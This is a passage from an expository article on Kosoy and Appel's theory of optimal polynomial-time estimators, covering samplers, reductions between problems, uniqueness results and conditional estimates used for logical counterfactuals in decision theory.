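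The theorem allows small errors both in how often each question comes up and in the average answers. These errors must belong to F_mon, the stricter version of F_uni that counts the largest error at any later budget. The proof compares a competitor at one budget with the estimator at every budget beyond some polynomial of it, so the sampler's errors must stay small as the budget grows.

Requiring a sampler is restrictive. For example, it is easy to generate random logical formulas, but much harder to generate each one together with whether it is satisfiable. Choosing a solution first and building a formula around it would give only satisfiable formulas, and usually a different distribution.

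*Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* compares problems with samplers to the class NP ∩ coNP, the yes-or-no questions whose correct answer always has a short proof, whether it is yes or no. If a sampler always gives correct answers, the coin tosses that led it to a question are such a proof, because anyone can rerun the sampler with the same tosses and read off the answer. For the 600-digit number, the tosses reveal the two primes.

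That post required the answers to be almost always nearly correct. Its author later deleted the examples because they met only a weaker condition. *Bounded Solomonoff induction using optimal predictor schemes*, a post that applies the theory to predicting sequences, then defined "weak generators", whose answers have to be right only on average. It proved the existence theorem for them too. Kosoy and Appel's samplers follow the weaker definition. The comparison with NP ∩ coNP is looser for these samplers, because a single run can give a wrong answer and so doesn't prove that its answer is correct.

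### Learning from one's own examples

With a sampler, the estimator can find a good program by itself. Suppose that the budget k is 1,022 and the answers lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm considers programs of up to log(k + 2) bits, which is 10 bits here, and there are 2,047 of these if we include the empty one. The number of samples is twice the square of this length, or 200. To answer a question, the estimator does the following:

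1. Draw 200 questions with answers from the sampler.
2. Run each of the 2,047 programs on each of the 200 questions for 1,022 steps. Move any output outside the permitted range to the nearer end, and count an output that isn't a number as 0.
3. For each program, average the squared differences between its outputs and the sampler's answers.
4. Take the program with the lowest average, run it on the actual question for 1,022 steps, and give its output as the estimate.

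The trial runs take 2,047 × 200 × 1,022 steps, or about 418 million, not counting the sampler's. For larger budgets, the total grows roughly as 4k²(log k)², which is still polynomial.

This estimator uses only the sampler's advice, so it needs no advice if the sampler needs none. It is still optimal among all estimators with logarithmic advice. Their advice gives them no advantage in the long run, because the search tries every short string, including those that contain the other estimators' programs and advice.

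Every sample requires new coin tosses, so the theorem assumes that a polynomial increase in the budget multiplies the permitted number of tosses by at least log k. This is true if the estimator may toss polynomially many coins. In their introduction, Kosoy and Appel suggest that logarithmically many tosses are also enough, but the theorem's condition excludes this case because raising k to a fixed power multiplies log k only by a constant.

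### Picking the right program

The program with the lowest average on 200 samples may not have the lowest Brier score, because the sampler's answers can be noisy and one of the 2,047 programs may get a low average by chance.

The noise turns out to be harmless. Let q be a program's estimate, f the true answer and t the sampler's answer. Then

E[(q − t)²] = E[(q − f)²] + E[(f − t)²],

because t is right on average for each question, so the cross term is zero. (This is the same calculation that shows the Brier score to be proper.) The last term is the same for every program. If the true answer is always 0.3 and the sampler always says 0 or 1, for example, the noise adds 0.21 to each program's expected result and leaves their order unchanged. Proposition 5.5 proves this for samplers with small errors.

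Kosoy and Appel use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the effect of luck. If we average s independent numbers between 0 and 1, the chance that the average exceeds its expected value by δ or more is at most e^(−2sδ²), and the same bound holds for falling short. Let L be the maximum length of the programs. The proof takes δ = 1/√L and s = 2L², which gives a chance of at most e^(−4L) for each program. The chosen program's true score can be more than 2δ above the best only if the best program looks worse than it is by more than δ or some other program looks better than it is by more than δ. There are about 2^(L+1) programs, but e^(−4L) shrinks much faster than their number grows. With L = 10, the chance of such a choice is below one in 100 trillion.

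(If the answers range from −1 to 1, a squared error can be as large as 4, and 2L² samples are too few for the bound that Kosoy and Appel state. Multiplying the number of samples by a constant repairs the proof.)

For L = 10, however, 2δ is 0.63. A program that always outputs 1/2 never scores worse than 0.25 on such answers, so this guarantee is useless. Reducing 2δ to 0.02 would require L = 10,000, and k would then be about 2 to the power 10,000. This slow decrease is enough for the theorem because the sum of 1/(k log k) × 1/√(log k) over all budgets is finite, which is all F_uni requires.

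The older algorithm in *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* is more careful. It tries the first k strings as programs and draws j·k samples, where j is the size of the question. The table compares the two algorithms for k = 1,022 and j = 20. In both columns, the last row comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

| | Kosoy and Appel | *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 2,047 | 1,022 |
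| Samples | 200 | 20,440 |
| Steps for the trial runs | 418 million | 21 billion |
| Distance from the best score, with 99% certainty | at most 0.35 | at most 0.034 |

The older version gives a useful guarantee at this budget, but it takes about fifty times the work. Kosoy and Appel's version draws far fewer samples and needs fewer coin tosses as a result, so their theorem also covers estimators with a tighter limit on randomness.

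### Levin search and agnostic learning

The idea of trying all programs dates back at least to Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, which solves problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a number. It runs all programs side by side, gives longer programs a smaller share of the time, and stops when one of them outputs a correct solution. Compared with any particular program that solves the problem, the search is slower only by a constant factor and the time spent checking solutions, but that factor doubles with every extra bit in the program.

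Levin's method doesn't work directly for estimates, because nobody can check whether 24% was a good estimate for one number. Kosoy and Appel's algorithm instead tests the programs on questions from the sampler, for which it has the answers. Kosoy and Appel also mention Boaz Barak's method for yes-or-no questions, which uses "instance checkers", procedures that test a program's answer by running the program on further questions. Barak's algorithms, like Levin's, are meant to give exact answers in the shortest possible time, while an optimal estimator is meant to have the lowest error possible in a limited time.

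Long programs are as much of a problem here as in Levin's search. A program of 40 bits, the length of five characters of text, becomes a candidate only when the budget reaches about a trillion. The trial runs for a single answer then take about 8 × 10²⁷ steps, or about 245 years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second. The algorithm proves that an optimal estimator exists, but it is too slow to use.

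The other related idea is *agnostic PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning*. A learner sees labeled examples and has to choose a rule from a given class. In the agnostic version, none of the rules needs to be correct, and the learner only has to find one that is probably almost as good as the best in the class. For a finite class, it is enough to choose the rule with the lowest error on the examples, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. Here the rules are about 2k programs, so a number of examples polynomial in log k is enough.

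This learner makes its own examples instead of getting them from the world as an ordinary learner does, so it learns nothing that it couldn't have worked out from the sampler's program. It improves its estimates by computing more, like the friend who tries more divisors on the licence plate.

### What F_uni counts as certain

A problem that takes longer than polynomial time to solve can still count as solved under F_uni. Proposition 5.6 implies that an estimator is perfect under F_uni if its error becomes small once its budget is quasi-polynomial, and stays small. Quasi-polynomial time means at most 2^((log j)ᵐ) steps for some fixed m, up to constants in the exponent. This is polynomial for m = 1, but for larger m it eventually exceeds every polynomial.

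We can see the reason by comparing running times on the log log scale:

| Running time for questions of j bits | log log of the time, j = 1,024 | log log of the time, j = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|
| j³ | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 2^((log j)²) | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| 2ʲ | 10 | 20 |

The second row is always twice log log j, and with an exponent m it would be m times log log j. The total F_uni allows is also a constant multiple of log log p(j), so it covers even an error of 1 at every budget up to p(j). It doesn't cover the same error at every budget up to an exponential time, because log j eventually exceeds every multiple of log log j.

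László Babai's 2015 algorithm, for example, decides in quasi-polynomial time whether two networks have the same structure (the graph isomorphism problem). Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this, but under F_uni an optimal estimator has to assign the correct answer a probability close to 1. That may be out of reach in practice, because for questions of 1,024 bits the running time in the second row is 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take the machine from the last example about 40,000 years.

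So an optimal estimate under F_uni reflects less uncertainty than the phrase "polynomial time" suggests. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* attributes the remaining uncertainty to the gap between quasi-polynomial resources and the resources needed to solve the problem. The estimate for the 600-digit number is probably still uncertain in this sense, because the best known factoring methods are slower than quasi-polynomial.

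### No safe budget

Someone who uses an optimal estimator has to choose a budget k, but under F_uni no function g(j) of the question size j is a safe choice. Suppose, in the example of the competitor with k² steps, that the questions of each size j take slightly more than g(j) steps to answer. A user who always sets k = g(j) never gives the estimator quite enough time, while the competitor, with g(j)² steps, answers every question. The estimator is still optimal, because for each j the bad budgets take up only about one unit of the log log scale, even though the user's budget is always one of them.

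In the comments on *Optimal predictor schemes*, Kosoy explained that the guarantee holds only for an average over budgets. One could therefore draw the budget k at random, up to some limit, with probability proportional to 1/(k log k). The estimator's expected disadvantage against a given competitor with the same budget then tends to zero as the questions grow, if the limit grows faster than every quasi-polynomial function. Kosoy added that a perfect estimator can be amplified so that its error vanishes along a fixed schedule.

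Kosoy also pointed out that such a limit can remain far below exponential, for example 2 to the power (log j)^(log log j). But this is smaller than 2ʲ only for questions of more than 65,536 bits, and for 1,024 bits it is about 2²⁰⁹⁹. Kosoy thought the theory could be changed to use polynomials instead of quasi-polynomials, but avoided this because it would require assumptions about the model of computation.

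## When they do not exist, and how estimates transfer between problems

Every problem has an optimal estimator with advice (Theorem 5.1). The estimator needs no advice if some algorithm without advice can produce questions together with their answers (Theorem 5.2). Otherwise, a problem may have no optimal estimator that works without advice. Kosoy and Appel show this with problems in which all questions of the same size have the same answer.

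### One answer for each size

Let h(1), h(2), h(3), … be a sequence of answers, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The only question of size k is a string of k ones, and its answer is h(k). To get a sequence that no program can compute, let h(k) be 1 if the program spelled out by the binary digits of k eventually halts. Suppose that errors count as small enough to ignore only if they are negligible. Then the impossibility argument runs as follows:

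1. One bit of advice for each size can store h(k). An estimator that outputs this bit is always right, so it is perfect (Proposition 5.7).
2. Let P be a uniform estimator (one that uses no advice) that is optimal among uniform estimators. By Proposition 2.13, P is still optimal when its competitors may use a constant amount of advice.
3. The estimator from step 1 is one of those competitors, and its Brier score is zero. The score of P is therefore negligible, so P is perfect too.
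4. If we round the estimates of P, we get h(k) at all but finitely many sizes, and a table can supply the rest. (If P tosses coins, we can try every sequence of tosses and take the majority.) But no program computes h, so P can't exist.

Step 2 works because a competitor whose advice has at most l bits can receive only finitely many strings, 2^(l+1) − 1 in total. If we fix one string for all sizes, we get a competitor without advice, and P does worse than it by at most an error in the fall space. At each size, the original competitor behaves like one of these fixed versions, so P does worse than it by at most the sum of their errors, which is also in the fall space. With logarithmic advice, the number of strings would grow with k and this argument would fail.

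For the sequence h, two very simple competitors are enough:

| Estimate | Score at sizes where h(k) = 0 | Score at sizes where h(k) = 1 | Average if half the answers are yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The definition of an optimal estimator compares scores at each size separately, so the estimator has to do nearly as well as "always 0" at sizes where the answer is no and nearly as well as "always 1" at sizes where it is yes. This means it has to be nearly right at every size. If the answers looked like coin tosses, a sensible person would answer 1/2, which beats "always 0" and "always 1" on average over sizes. But a good score at one size can't offset a bad one at another. The constant 1/2 is optimal for a hard-core bit only because there are many questions of each size, about half of them with the answer yes.

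The sequence can also be computable. Let h(k) instead be 1 if the program halts within 2ᵏ steps. Running the program for 2ᵏ steps is enough to compute h(k), but the time hierarchy theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute it for every k. The problem therefore has no optimal estimator that works without coins or advice.

### Why sampling does not help

The questions in this example are easy to sample, since an algorithm only has to write k ones. But Theorem 5.2 requires the sampler to also produce answers that are right on average. All the answers at size k equal h(k), so we could run such a sampler many times and average its answers to recover h(k). A uniform sampler would therefore already solve the problem. Questions of other sizes don't help, because their answers may contain no information about h(k).

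The impossibility proof does use a sampler for the questions alone. If the question of size k were a string of k ones followed by h(k), an estimator could read the answer from the question, however hard the sequence was to compute. A uniform sampler for the questions rules this out. Proposition 5.8 uses the sampler to turn an optimal estimator into an algorithm that computes h(k) from k alone. The algorithm draws a question, runs the estimator on it and rounds the result.

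The conclusion is weaker under F_uni, where the argument rules out uniform optimal estimators only for sequences that take longer than quasi-polynomial time to compute. Proposition 5.9 shows that a uniform optimal estimator, together with a uniform sampler for the questions, would give a randomized algorithm that computes the sequence in quasi-polynomial time and is right with probability at least 2/3. The algorithm draws its budget k at random, with probability proportional to 1/(k log k). F_uni limits the sum of the weighted errors to M·log log p(j) for questions of size j, while the weights of all the budgets up to 2^((log p(j))ᵐ) add up to about 0.48·m·log log p(j). The average error is therefore at most about M/(0.48m), which a large enough m reduces to 1/6. The algorithm can only approximate the distribution of budgets, which adds at most another 1/6.

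### Reductions that lose information

Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient algorithm that turns each question of A into a question of B with the same answer, so anyone who can solve B can also solve A. In average-case complexity, the reduction also must not turn typical questions of A into rare questions of B, because an algorithm that solves most questions of B may fail on the rare ones.

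These conditions are enough for exact solutions but not for optimal estimates. Kosoy and Appel show this with a hard-core bit, which is 1 if the number of positions where the strings x and y both have a 1 is odd. In the hidden-bit problem, the question consists of f(x) and y, where f is a one-to-one one-way function, and the best efficient estimate is 1/2. In the counting problem, the question consists of x and y, so we can count the positions and get a score of zero.

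Replacing x with f(x) reduces the counting problem to the hidden-bit problem. It keeps every answer the same, and the resulting questions have exactly the right distribution. But if we use this reduction to transfer the optimal estimate, we get 1/2 for the counting problem, with a score of 1/4 instead of zero, because the reduction discards x. For x = 1011 and y = 0110, we would answer 1/2 although we can see that the answer is 1. Discarding x would do no harm if we had an exact answer to the hidden-bit problem, but x can improve an estimate.

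*Optimal predictors and conditional probability*, a forum post, includes a theorem about pairs of independent questions. A reader asked in the comments whether the theorem wrongly implies that we should square the estimate when both questions in a pair are the same. For example, suppose q asks whether a hidden bit is 1, and we turn it into the pair (q, q), which asks whether both bits are 1. The answer stays the same. The estimate 1/4 is optimal for independent pairs, but its average squared error for a single bit is about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the estimate 1/2. The reply was that turning q into (q, q) isn't a valid reduction, because identical pairs are so rare among all pairs that an estimator can be wrong about all of them and still be optimal.

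### Reductions that can be undone

For a reduction to preserve optimal estimates, Kosoy and Appel require it to be *pseudo-invertible*. Given a typical question of B that the reduction produces, an efficient algorithm must be able to draw a random question from those mapped to it, with approximately the right probabilities. The algorithm doesn't have to recover the original question. In the simplest version (Definition 4.1), the questions produced must also follow the distribution of B, and their answers must match those of the original questions, up to errors in the fall space.

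For example, let N be a 600-digit product of two random 300-digit primes. Problem B is to decide whether the smaller prime leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4. In problem A, the input is 2ʲN, with j drawn at random from 0 to 9, and the task is to decide the same thing about the smaller odd prime factor. The reduction from A to B divides the input by 2 until it is odd, which gives N. Ten inputs to A reduce to the same N, and we can easily sample one of them by drawing a new j and multiplying N by 2ʲ.

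With such a reduction, we can apply any optimal estimator for B to the images of A's questions and get an optimal estimator for A (Theorem 4.1). Suppose that some competitor Q did noticeably better on A. Given a question N of problem B, we could then choose a random j and output Q's answer to 2ʲN. Since 2ʲN has the same answer as N and the same distribution as the questions of A, this method would score as well on B as Q does on A. It would then beat the optimal estimator for B, which is impossible. The argument fails for the counting problem because we would have to find x from f(x), and f is one-way.

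A similar result holds for F♯-optimal estimators (Corollary 4.1). It follows from the theorem about products of independent estimates if we take the second answer to always be 1.

### What the general reductions preserve

*Optimal predictors for global probability measures*, another forum post, defined pseudo-invertible reductions for problems with a single distribution over questions of every size. The definition in the paper's final version (Definition 4.11) is broader. A reduction may change the size of a question from k to a polynomial p(k), as long as we can recover k from p(k). The images may also make up only part of B's questions, if an efficient algorithm can compute a bounded weight that turns the distribution of B into that of the images. If the images were a tenth of B's questions, the weight would be 10. For the pairs (q, q), with q drawn uniformly from the strings of k bits,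 it would have to be 2ᵏ, which isn't bounded.

*Stability of optimal predictor schemes under a broader class of reductions* also allows a reduction to preserve the answer only on average. Suppose that each question of A is to find, for a list of a million 600-digit numbers like N, the share whose smaller prime factor leaves remainder 1. The reduction picks one number from the list at random. The answer for that number is either 0 or 1, but its average over the random choices equals the share, which may be 0.47. The reduction is pseudo-invertible because, given one number, we can generate the others and put the given number in a random place among them. To estimate the share, we repeat the random choice and average the estimates for the chosen numbers. With γ repetitions, the bound on the sampling error is 1/√γ, or 0.01 for 10,000 repetitions.

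For a pseudo-invertible reduction from A to B in this broad sense, Kosoy and Appel prove two results:

- If B has an F♯-optimal estimator, so does A (Corollary 4.4).
- If B has an optimal estimator, so does A, as long as the fall space for A is ample (Corollary 4.5).

The fall space for A must contain every error that the one for B permits, after adjusting for the change of size. It must also contain 1/√γ for some polynomial number of repetitions γ, so it can't consist only of negligible errors. The estimator needs enough coin tosses to carry out the repetitions. If the reduction preserves answers individually, one run is enough and the fall space doesn't have to contain 1/√γ (Corollaries 4.2 and 4.3).

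Kosoy and Appel prove the two results separately because deriving one from the other through Theorem 2.1 would replace the errors with their square roots.

### One problem for a whole class

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Kosoy and Appel construct a complete problem for sampled NP. A problem in this class consists of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short proof, and an efficient algorithm can sample the questions, though not necessarily their answers. One example is deciding whether a random logical formula is satisfiable.

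The construction (Theorem 4.4) adapts a standard one from Goldreich's textbook on complexity theory. Each question of the complete problem has four parts:

- a random string b, which we read as a program for checking proofs;
- a number k, the time limit;
- a random string a, which we read as a program for sampling questions;
- the string x that the program a produces from random coin tosses within k steps.

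The answer is yes if the program b accepts some k-bit proof for x within k steps (Example 4.1). If b doesn't begin with a valid program, the answer is no.

Each problem in the class has its own checking program and sampling program. The reduction puts these programs at the beginning of b and a, fills the remaining space with random bits, sets a long enough time limit, and copies the original question into the fourth part. Reading the fourth part undoes the reduction.

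The reduction is valid even though these images are rare. If each program has 100 bits, the probability that a random question of the complete problem begins with both is 2⁻²⁰⁰. This probability doesn't change as the questions grow, so the weight of 2²⁰⁰ is bounded. In practice, though, the transferred guarantee is useless at any feasible size. The weight multiplies the permitted error by about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so an error of 1/(k+1) on the complete problem gives a bound below 1 only when k exceeds 10⁶⁰.

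With a suitable fall space, an F♯-optimal estimator for the complete problem therefore yields one for every problem in sampled NP (Corollary 4.6). If the fall space is ample, the same holds for optimal estimators (Corollary 4.7). Both corollaries allow an additional parameter for the computing budget, and versions of F_uni can satisfy their conditions. With logarithmic advice, Theorem 5.1 already provides an optimal estimator for each of these problems, so the transfer matters mainly for estimators with less advice. With only constant advice or none, F_uni isn't ample, so only Corollary 4.6 can apply.

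A similar construction gives a complete problem for questions that take exponential time to answer (Example 4.2). *Towards reflection with relative optimal predictor schemes* contains an earlier version.

### How non-existence spreads

Reductions also transfer impossibility results, in the opposite direction. If A has no F♯-optimal estimator and a suitable reduction leads from A to B, then B has none either, because the reduction would turn an F♯-optimal estimator for B into one for A.

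This makes a uniform estimator for the complete problem unlikely. Let h(k) now be 1 if the program spelled out by the binary digits of k accepts some input of k bits within k steps. An accepted input is a short proof that the answer is yes, and the only question of size k is a string of k ones, so the problem belongs to sampled NP. There is no known method for answering it for every k in quasi-polynomial time, even with coin tosses. If no such method exists, Proposition 5.9 implies that the problem has no uniform optimal estimator under F_uni. It then has no F♯-optimal one, and neither does the complete problem. Kosoy and Appel say that more specialised reductions would extend this from F♯-optimal to optimal estimators, but omit the details.

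The argument doesn't apply to estimators with a constant amount of advice, since a single bit for each size is enough to answer the question about h(k). Kosoy and Appel leave open whether the complete problem has an optimal estimator of this kind. They relate the question to Impagliazzo's 1995 description of five possible worlds, which differ in how hard NP problems are. In one of these, Heuristica, some NP problems are hard in the worst case but all are easy on typical questions. If we live in a version of Heuristica, which complexity theorists consider unlikely, the complete problem has a perfect estimator, and that estimator is also optimal. If there is no perfect estimator, an optimal one might still exist, and Kosoy and Appel suggest that whether it does could divide Impagliazzo's worlds further.

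## How far the estimates are unique

If a problem has an optimal estimator, it has many, unlike an ordinary expected value, which is a single number. For example, adding 2⁻ᵏ to every estimate gives another optimal estimator. Kosoy and Appel therefore ask how far two optimal estimators for the same problem can differ.

### Two efficient estimators have to agree

Let P and Q be F♯-optimal for the same problem, so that no efficient adversary can win more than an error in the fall space F by betting against either. Theorem 5.3 states that

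E[(P(x) − Q(x))²]

is then in F as well. The theorem also assumes that the questions have at most polynomial length, except with a probability in F. This is probably because the adversary receives the question and the estimate together, and in polynomial time she could not read past a very long question to reach the estimate.

The proof uses the difference P − Q as the stake against both estimators. An adversary who bets it against P wins E[(P − f)(P − Q)], which is at most some ε₁ in F. Betting it against Q gives E[(Q − f)(P − Q)], which is at least −ε₂ for some ε₂ in F. When we subtract the second average from the first, the true answer f cancels:

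E[(P − Q)²] = E[(P − f)(P − Q)] − E[(Q − f)(P − Q)] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

If ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.0001, the typical difference between the two estimates is at most 0.014.

P and Q both have to be efficient, because the adversary must run each one to bet against the other. The truth has no errors, so nobody can profit from betting against it, but it can be far from an optimal estimate. For a hard-core bit, the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimate, yet it differs from the truth by 1/2 on every question. An adversary who staked 1/2 minus the truth would win 1/4 on average, but no efficient adversary can compute that stake.

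The two estimators must also be optimal under the same limits on coins and advice. Suppose a function is one-way against algorithms without advice, but polynomial advice is enough to invert it. The best estimate of its hard-core bit is then 1/2 without advice and the bit's exact value with polynomial advice.

Estimators that are optimal but not F♯-optimal have to agree too. To see this, take the average of P and Q as a competitor. Its score is

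E[((P + Q)/2 − f)²] = ½E[(P − f)²] + ½E[(Q − f)²] − ¼E[(P − Q)²].

For example, if P gives a question 60% and Q gives it 20%, their average is 40%. Whether the answer is yes or no, the average's squared error is 0.04 lower than the mean of the squared errors of P and Q. Since neither P nor Q can be worse than the average by more than an error in F, E[(P − Q)²] is at most twice the sum of these two errors in F. This argument does not require advice or square roots.

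The uniqueness result also applies to two runs of the same randomized estimator, each with its own coin tosses. If the runs often disagreed, averaging them would improve the score, so an optimal estimator gives nearly the same answer each time. The estimator that learns from its own examples may choose a different program on each run. If it is optimal, these programs must still give similar estimates on most questions, except at budgets that are negligible under F_uni.

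### Anything close enough is also optimal

The converse holds for efficient estimators. It is Theorem A.7 in both *Optimal predictor schemes*, where it applies to families of circuits, and *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice*. Both posts call two predictors *similar* if their average squared difference is small enough to ignore. If P is optimal, an efficient predictor Q is optimal exactly when it is similar to P. *Optimal predictors for global probability measures* contains the same result for problems with a single distribution over questions of every size.

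We can prove the converse with another competitor, 2P − Q, which lies as far from P as Q does, but on the opposite side. The scores of Q and 2P − Q add up to

2E[(P − f)²] + 2E[(P − Q)²].

Since P is optimal, 2P − Q can score better than P by at most some ε in F. The score of Q is therefore at most E[(P − f)²] + 2E[(P − Q)²] + ε. If Q is close to P, this bound differs from the score of P by an error in F, so Q is optimal too.

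The converse implies that an optimal estimator remains optimal after rounding if we keep enough digits at each size. Suppose we ignore errors of order 1/(k+1). At k = 1,000,000, rounding an estimate to three decimal places changes it by at most 0.0005. The square of this change is 0.00000025, which is less than 1/(k+1).

An estimate similar to an F♯-optimal one need not be F♯-optimal itself. With the same fall space, 1/2 is an F♯-optimal estimate for a hard-core bit, while 1/2 + 1/√(k+1) is similar to 1/2 but isn't F♯-optimal.

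This kind of closeness is an equivalence relation among estimators whose answers depend very little on their coin tosses, which include all the optimal ones. Kosoy and Appel describe it as an equivalence relation on arbitrary estimators, but *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* notes that this fails for some randomized ones. If an estimator answers 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, the average squared difference between two independent runs is 1/2, so the estimator isn't close to itself.

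### Where optimal estimators can differ

The theorem limits only the average squared difference between two optimal estimators. If that average is 0.0001, the estimators can differ by 0.1 on 1% of the questions, or by 1 on one question in ten thousand. They can give any values on strings that never occur as questions.

The theorem also does not determine the estimate for a particular question. For example, the licence plate number 7614829 has 23 binary digits. If the only parameter is the number of digits, an optimal estimator can give this number any probability, because changing its answers for numbers of a single length does not affect optimality.

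Under F_uni, two optimal estimators can disagree on every question at some computing budgets. Suppose that, with a budget of k, one estimator runs for k steps and another runs for k² steps. If questions of some size take 2⁶⁴ steps to answer, then at budgets between 2³² and 2⁶⁴ the first may answer 1/2 while the second is exactly right. Both can be optimal because this range is short on the log log scale.

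Estimates that have to pass only a few tests may have little in common. Suppose that half the answers are 1 and half are 0, and that the only test is the constant 1, which checks whether the average error is zero:

| Estimate | Average error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The true answer | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of the true answer | 0 | 1 |

All three estimates pass the tests. The proof of Theorem 5.3 doesn't apply here because the difference between two of these estimates is not one of the tests. If two estimates P and Q were themselves tests, and both passed every test to within ε, their average squared difference would be at most 4ε.

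A large class of tests may not make the estimate unique either. If the truth is the hash function of Trevisan and colleagues, which circuits of size s can barely predict, then the constant 0 and the function itself both pass all tests of that size to within 0.1. The two estimates still differ by 1 on every question, because the function's values are −1 and 1.

### What if a false statement were true?

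A conditional estimate is an estimate of f(x) given that x satisfies M. It only has to be optimal where M is true, so Theorem 5.3 does not constrain its values where M is false. But we need those values to say what would have happened if M had been true.

Classical logic doesn't provide them, because a false statement implies every other statement, which logicians call the principle of explosion. The number 7614829 is composite, so it is true both that if it is prime, it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and that if it is prime, it leaves remainder 3. Probability theory doesn't help a logically omniscient reasoner either. She assigns probability 0 to the number being prime, so the formula for conditional probability would require dividing 0 by 0.

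Theorem 5.4 gives an answer when it is hard enough to tell that M fails. Let R be an F♯-optimal estimate of whether M holds, and suppose that R is never below some positive number r, which may depend on K. Let P and Q be F♯-optimal estimates of f given M, with values between 0 and 1. If M holds for a share D(M) of the questions, the theorem allows an adversary to win up to ε/D(M) against P or Q, where ε is the most she can win against R. The argument is as follows:

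1. Over the questions that satisfy M, Theorem 5.3 limits the average of (P − Q)² to 2ε/D(M). These questions are a share D(M) of the total, so they contribute at most 2ε to the average over all questions.
2. An adversary can run P and Q and stake (P − Q)² against R. She wins at most ε, so E[R·(P − Q)²] is at most 2ε + ε = 3ε.
3. Since R is at least r, the average of (P − Q)² over all questions, including those where M is false, is at most 3ε/r.

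If P and Q agreed where M is true and disagreed where it is false, their disagreement would be an efficient way to detect that M is false. The estimate R would have to be close to zero on the questions where M is false. For ε = 0.0001 and r = 1/2, the typical difference between P and Q is at most 0.024. The bound rises to 0.17 for r = 1/100 and to 0.55 for r = 1/1000, which barely constrains the difference.

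Consider a machine that displays a number and an encrypted bit, which is hard-core and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 1, the machine pays the displayed number, and if the bit is 0, it pays 1 minus that number. Suppose the display shows 0.3 and the bit is 0, so the machine pays 0.7. How much would it have paid if the bit had been 1?

The answer is 0.3 by the rules of the machine. The estimate has to be about 0.3 whether the bit is 1 or 0, apart from rare exceptions. An estimator that answered 0.3 when the bit is 1 and 0.7 when it is 0 would do just as well on the questions that satisfy the condition, but anyone could then find the bit by comparing the estimate with the display, which no efficient algorithm can do. Dividing one estimate by another gives the same number. The estimate of "the payment if the bit is 1, and otherwise 0" is 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15, and dividing it by the probability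 of 1/2 gives 0.3. Kosoy and Appel make the general point that if an efficient algorithm computes f correctly whenever M holds, the quotient will be close to that algorithm's output even where M fails.

If an efficient algorithm can recognise when M is false, the conditional estimate can take any value in those cases. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a number is prime, so an estimate of the remainder "given that the number is prime" can take any value on the composite numbers. *Optimal predictors for global probability measures* sets the quotient to 1 wherever the estimate of the condition is 0.

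The earlier forum post *Logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes* contains a forerunner of Theorem 5.4. The forerunner relies on factors that keep every permitted error within the permitted size, while Theorem 5.4 lets the permitted error grow as the condition becomes rarer or easier to rule out.

### Agents that toss coins

Kosoy and Appel mention the hope that such answers could resolve paradoxes in decision theory. If an agent is a deterministic program, it has only one output in a given situation, so "the program outputs b" is false for every action b except the one it takes. To choose well, the agent still has to compare what would follow from each action. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory makes this comparison informally, using the expected utility conditional on each possible output of the agent's program.

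In 2016 Kosoy proposed using optimal estimates for these conditional expectations. But the estimators that an agent needs for this generally receive random advice, so the agent's choice is also random. The agent then has no single output to condition on, only a probability for each action.

Suppose that the agent is choosing between A, which is worth 5, and B, which is worth 10. It can't work out its own probabilities, and considers two cases equally likely:

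| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Case 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.5 |

One obvious method weights each case by the probability of the action. This gives 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 5.9 for A and 9.1 for B, which are both wrong. Kosoy objected that the method resembles evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would be evidence for. The method also gives an answer with case 1 alone, where it would assign 5.5 to both actions.

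Kosoy instead proposed a linear regression of utility on the probabilities of the actions, p_A and p_B. It estimates the values of the two actions, a and b, by minimising the average squared difference between the utility and p_A·a + p_B·b. In the example, 0.9a + 0.1b = 5.5 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 9.5, so a = 5 and b = 10. Case 1 alone gives one equation for two unknowns, so the regression has no unique solution. When the probabilities are always 0 or 1, the regression gives the ordinary conditional expectation.

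Kosoy proved a version of Theorem 5.4 for this method. Instead of a lower bound on the estimate of M, it assumes a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that contains the estimated products of the action probabilities. If an efficient estimator could predict these probabilities exactly, the smallest eigenvalue would be zero and the theorem would not apply. The values of the actions are therefore unique only if the agent is uncertain enough about its own choice. An agent that can easily predict that it won't take an action may assign that action any value, and a bad value could be why it never takes the action.

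### What stays the same

Even a unique conditional estimate may not be the counterfactual we want. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives the example of someone who guesses that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. We would say that if she had guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails and she would have been right. But we could instead hold fixed the fact that the guess and the coin differ, and then if she had guessed tails, the coin would have landed heads. We can learn from a causal model that the coin is what stays the same, but not from a joint probability distribution over the guess and the coin. According to the post, logical induction provides only a joint distribution over logical facts.

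Optimal estimators have the same limitation. Suppose that the guess is a hard-core bit, so Theorem 5.4 applies to the condition "the guess is tails". The estimate then depends on what else the question reveals:

| What the question reveals besides the encrypted guess | Estimate that the coin lands heads, given a guess of tails |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the coin | 1/2 |
| The coin landed tails | 0 |
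| The guess and the coin differ | 1 |

In each row, any two optimal estimators nearly always agree on the number. A conditional estimate holds fixed whatever an efficient algorithm can learn from the question. Only the second row matches what we would ordinarily say about the coin. Someone who wants that answer has to choose the second row's question, which requires already knowing that the guess doesn't affect the coin.

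## Bounded predictors and unbounded ideals compared

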